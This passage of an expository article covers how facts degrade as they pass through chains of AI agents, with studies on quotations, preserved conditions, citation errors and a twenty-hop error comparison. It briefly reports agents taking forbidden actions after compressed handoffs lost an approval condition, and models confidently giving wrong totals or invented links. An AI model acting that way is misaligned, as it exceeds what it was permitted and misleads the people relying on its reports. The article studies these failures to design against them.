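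The same feature that makes a report better for an immediate decision can also make it worse for later work. In the service center example of Ao and colleagues, the center is one appointment over capacity and can solve the problem by finding an outside provider for any appointment. Each appointment has its own record of outside providers, and a specialist may send one bit about each record. The bit can show either whether one particular provider is available or whether at least one provider is. A yes about the particular provider completes the plan at once, while a yes about at least one provider only identifies a record worth opening.

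To illustrate their general result, suppose there are 100 appointments, each with a 10% chance that an outside provider is available. If a provider is available, it is equally likely to be any of 100 companies.

| What each specialist reports | Chance of naming a provider at once | Average records opened later | Most records opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one particular company is available | 9.5% | 9.1 | 100 |
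| Whether any company is available | 0% | 1.0 | 1 |

The chance of naming a provider immediately is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, because each company is available for a given appointment in only 1 of 1,000 cases. If no specialist names one, the coordinator has to open about ten records to find a provider. A developer who judged the reports by how often the coordinator could finish immediately would choose the design that needs nine times as much reading. The ratio grows without limit in larger versions of the example.

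Neither kind of report is always better. For a broad class of allocation problems, Ao and colleagues prove that the best system needs only these two kinds, though it may have to mix them. In one case, however large the team is, two specialists should report whether any provider is available and all the others should ask about a particular one. The specialists need different instructions even though they have the same abilities and the same kinds of records.

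If a note gives the substation's capacity as "40 megawatts, page 31", the planner can act on the figure at once and easily check it against the source. Leaving out either the figure or the page number would save only a few tokens.

### Quotations and copied fields

A message can also carry a small piece of the source. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) compared notes that kept a wrong total, $55, with notes that kept the items behind it, 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. Kwon then told the models that the subtotal for the pens was wrong, without giving the right answer. Models with the list corrected the total in at least 99% of cases, while models with only the total never did, even when filler text made their notes as long as the others.

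A note that gave only a conclusion was sometimes worse than an empty note. Grok-4.3 always declined to answer when the note was empty, but when the note contained a wrong total, it gave that total 57% of the time. Several other leading models declined in both cases, but when a form required a number, they gave the wrong total from the note 72% to 100% of the time. This is another reason to let agents answer "not known" on a form.

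A program wrote the notes in Kwon's main test. When a weak model decided what to keep, the share of corrected answers was between 49% and 88%.

Keeping the exact wording also preserves qualifications. In an example from *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026), a user asks a programming assistant to use type hints "everywhere", but the summary records only a preference for type hints. In artificial conversations with planted facts, a system that stored summaries gave exactly the right answer 14% of the time. Retrieving the original passages raised this to 91%, and storing extracted facts with a supporting quotation raised it to 93%.

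On two sets of longer, more natural conversations, the extracted facts scored much lower than the original passages, with 28.0% against 43.9% on one set and 45.4% against 67.4% on the other. These facts also came with quotations, but a quotation can't bring back a detail that the extractor ignored. Using the original passages cost 65% more per question, although the cost per correct answer was about the same.

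Conditions on an action need similar care. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs about tasks that an agent had to pause until someone met a condition, such as approving the release of a document. They described each condition in four fields: the instruction to stop, the missing requirement, the person who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. When software passed these fields on unchanged, every condition survived. Repeated compression weakened or lost 97% of them. Some messages still mentioned the missing approval, but only as a formality.

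Sun and colleagues then added the four fields to damaged handoffs. The next agent recognized the condition in 99.2% of cases, up from 6.2%, and took a forbidden action in none, down from 85.2%. The effect on actions may be unusually large because the next agent had been told not to stop for ordinary caveats. For the substation, each handoff should record "pending a study due in March" as a condition with an owner and a date, so that a relay can't turn it into background information.

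Software should copy these passages instead of asking a model to retype them. It can also check, without a model call, whether a quotation appears word for word in the filing. That check doesn't show whether the quotation supports the claim, because "can take about 40 megawatts" might be an exact quotation about a different substation.

### Identifiers and links

A filing number, a page number or a link takes less space than a quotation and lets a later agent read the surrounding text. Models often copy or produce such references correctly, but a real reference can still be the wrong one. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations by agents working on biomedical questions and found that only about 0.7% of the identifiers were invented. But 15.9% of the citations to real papers pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, an error that checking whether the paper exists would not catch.

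Web links failed more often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models invented 3% to 13% of the links they cited, and that 5% to 18% did not lead to a working page. Some of the broken links had once worked, so an agent may have retrieved the page. Agents with a link-testing tool reduced the share of broken links to under 1%.

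These error rates come from references that models wrote themselves. A system can avoid most invented links by having software record the address of each page an agent opens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide, also advises developers to record which agents see original material, which see only summaries, and whether a later agent can request new evidence. That access matters because the planner can't use even a correct page number if it has no way to request the filing.

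### When the source is private, long, changed or wrong

If the filing is confidential, an agent with permission can read it and answer the planner's questions. The answer is one hop from the source, however long the original chain was. The planner must trust that agent unless the utility has signed the relevant sentence separately, which lets the planner verify it without seeing the rest of the filing.

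A model is more likely to misread a long source, and the source may exceed the amount of text the model can take in. Searching for the relevant passages can work better than reading everything. On conversations of about 115,000 tokens, An found that answers from retrieved passages were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a model that read the whole history, although different judges scored the two. On conversations of about 26,000 tokens, reading everything was better, at 59.9% against 43.9%. A copied extract may also be too long to fit in the note. Kwon found that when a list of items was too long for the space, models treated the partial list as complete and gave wrong totals, unless the note recorded whether the list was complete.

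Ao and colleagues assume that records stay the same while agents plan, but real ones can change. Suppose the utility lowers its estimate to 35 megawatts after the research agent reads the filing. A planner that opens the new version will find that the chain's figure of 40 is wrong, although every relay copied it correctly. The newer figure is better for most decisions, but someone investigating why the planner reserved land needs the older version. A system can serve both purposes by saving a dated copy and keeping the link to the current page.

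If the source is wrong, re-grounding repeats its error and can make it more persistent. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) tested how slanted public comments affected chains of three agents that judged whether Taiwanese officials should lose their posts. When only the first agent saw the comments, their effect shrank by 54% along the chain because the later agents had factual evidence of their own. More of the effect remained when all three agents saw the comments. To check the utility's estimate, a planner needs a second source, such as a measurement of the substation's load, because rereading the same page would repeat any error in it.

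### Twenty hops compared

To compare the methods so far, suppose each has to relay whether the utility has finished its study. The answer travels 20 hops, and each agent's output is wrong 5% of the time, whether it reads the filing or another agent's message. To compare token use, assume the forty-page filing has 20,000 tokens and each message has 200.

| Arrangement | Arithmetic | Wrong at the end | Model calls | Tokens read |
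|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>)/2 | 44% | 20 | 24,000 |
| Wide layers, one agent's output | ½(1 − √(0.7/0.9)) | 5.9% | 400 | 628,000 |
| Wide layers, clean vote of three outputs | 3(0.059)² − 2(0.059)³ | 1.0% | 400 | 628,000 |
| Wide layers, half the errors shared | (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>)/2 | 32% | 400 | 628,000 |
| Chain re-grounded every fifth hop | (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>)/2 | 20% | 20 | 83,000 |
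| Last agent reads the filing | 0.05 | 5% | 1 | 20,000 |
| Three agents read the filing, clean vote | 3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³ | 0.7% | 3 | 60,000 |

Each wide layer has 20 agents. Agents in the first layer read the filing, and each later agent takes the majority of three messages from the layer before. A clean vote is one that software counts without error. In the row with shared errors, all the agents in a layer make the same mistake 2.5% of the time, and those mistakes alone account for the 32%.

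In the re-grounded chain, relays 1, 6, 11 and 16 take the answer from the filing, so the last output is five hops from a reading. Re-grounding every second hop would lower the error to 9.5%, but ten relays would have to read the filing, for a total of 202,000 tokens. The last two rows include only the calls needed for this fact, so any other work the chain does would use additional tokens.

Three direct readers are more accurate than the wide layers and read less than a tenth as many tokens. They resemble the first wide layer followed immediately by a vote. The remaining layers add errors and then remove most of them.

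Narrower layers save money but make the final vote less accurate. With three agents per layer, the network needs 60 calls, and the majority goes wrong at each layer with probability 0.00725. After 20 layers, the final vote is wrong with probability (1 − 0.9855<sup>20</sup>)/2, or about 13%. Layers of three did better in the earlier calculation because agents made their errors while reading, so those that read the same message could make different mistakes. Here every agent in the next layer receives the same wrong output.

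Direct reading also limits the damage from shared errors. If the three readers make the same mistake 2.5% of the time and err independently at about the same rate otherwise, their vote is wrong about 2.7% of the time. The error rate of the wide layers reaches 32% because the same risk recurs 20 times.

The best point to reread the source depends on whether the agents copy the answer or calculate with it. If they only copy it, the latest reading matters most, and earlier readings help only agents that act on the answer along the way. If they calculate with it, as in the pipeline of Bu and colleagues, an early correction helps more because later stages build on the result.

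Direct reading looks best if we assume that a forty-page filing is as easy to read correctly as a short message. But an agent that misread the filing 20% of the time would still do much better than the plain chain, and about as well as the chain re-grounded every fifth hop. If three such agents erred independently, their majority vote would be wrong about 10% of the time.

A page number can further reduce the tokens needed for direct reading. If a page has 500 tokens, three readers need only 1,500 tokens instead of 60,000. But if each relay damages the number 5% of the time, it would arrive intact only 36% of the time after 20 hops. A reader that finds nothing about the study on the page can then read the whole filing, so most wrong page numbers would add tokens without reducing accuracy. On average, a reader would need about 13,300 tokens. If software carries the page number outside the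 text that the models rewrite, the reader needs only 500.
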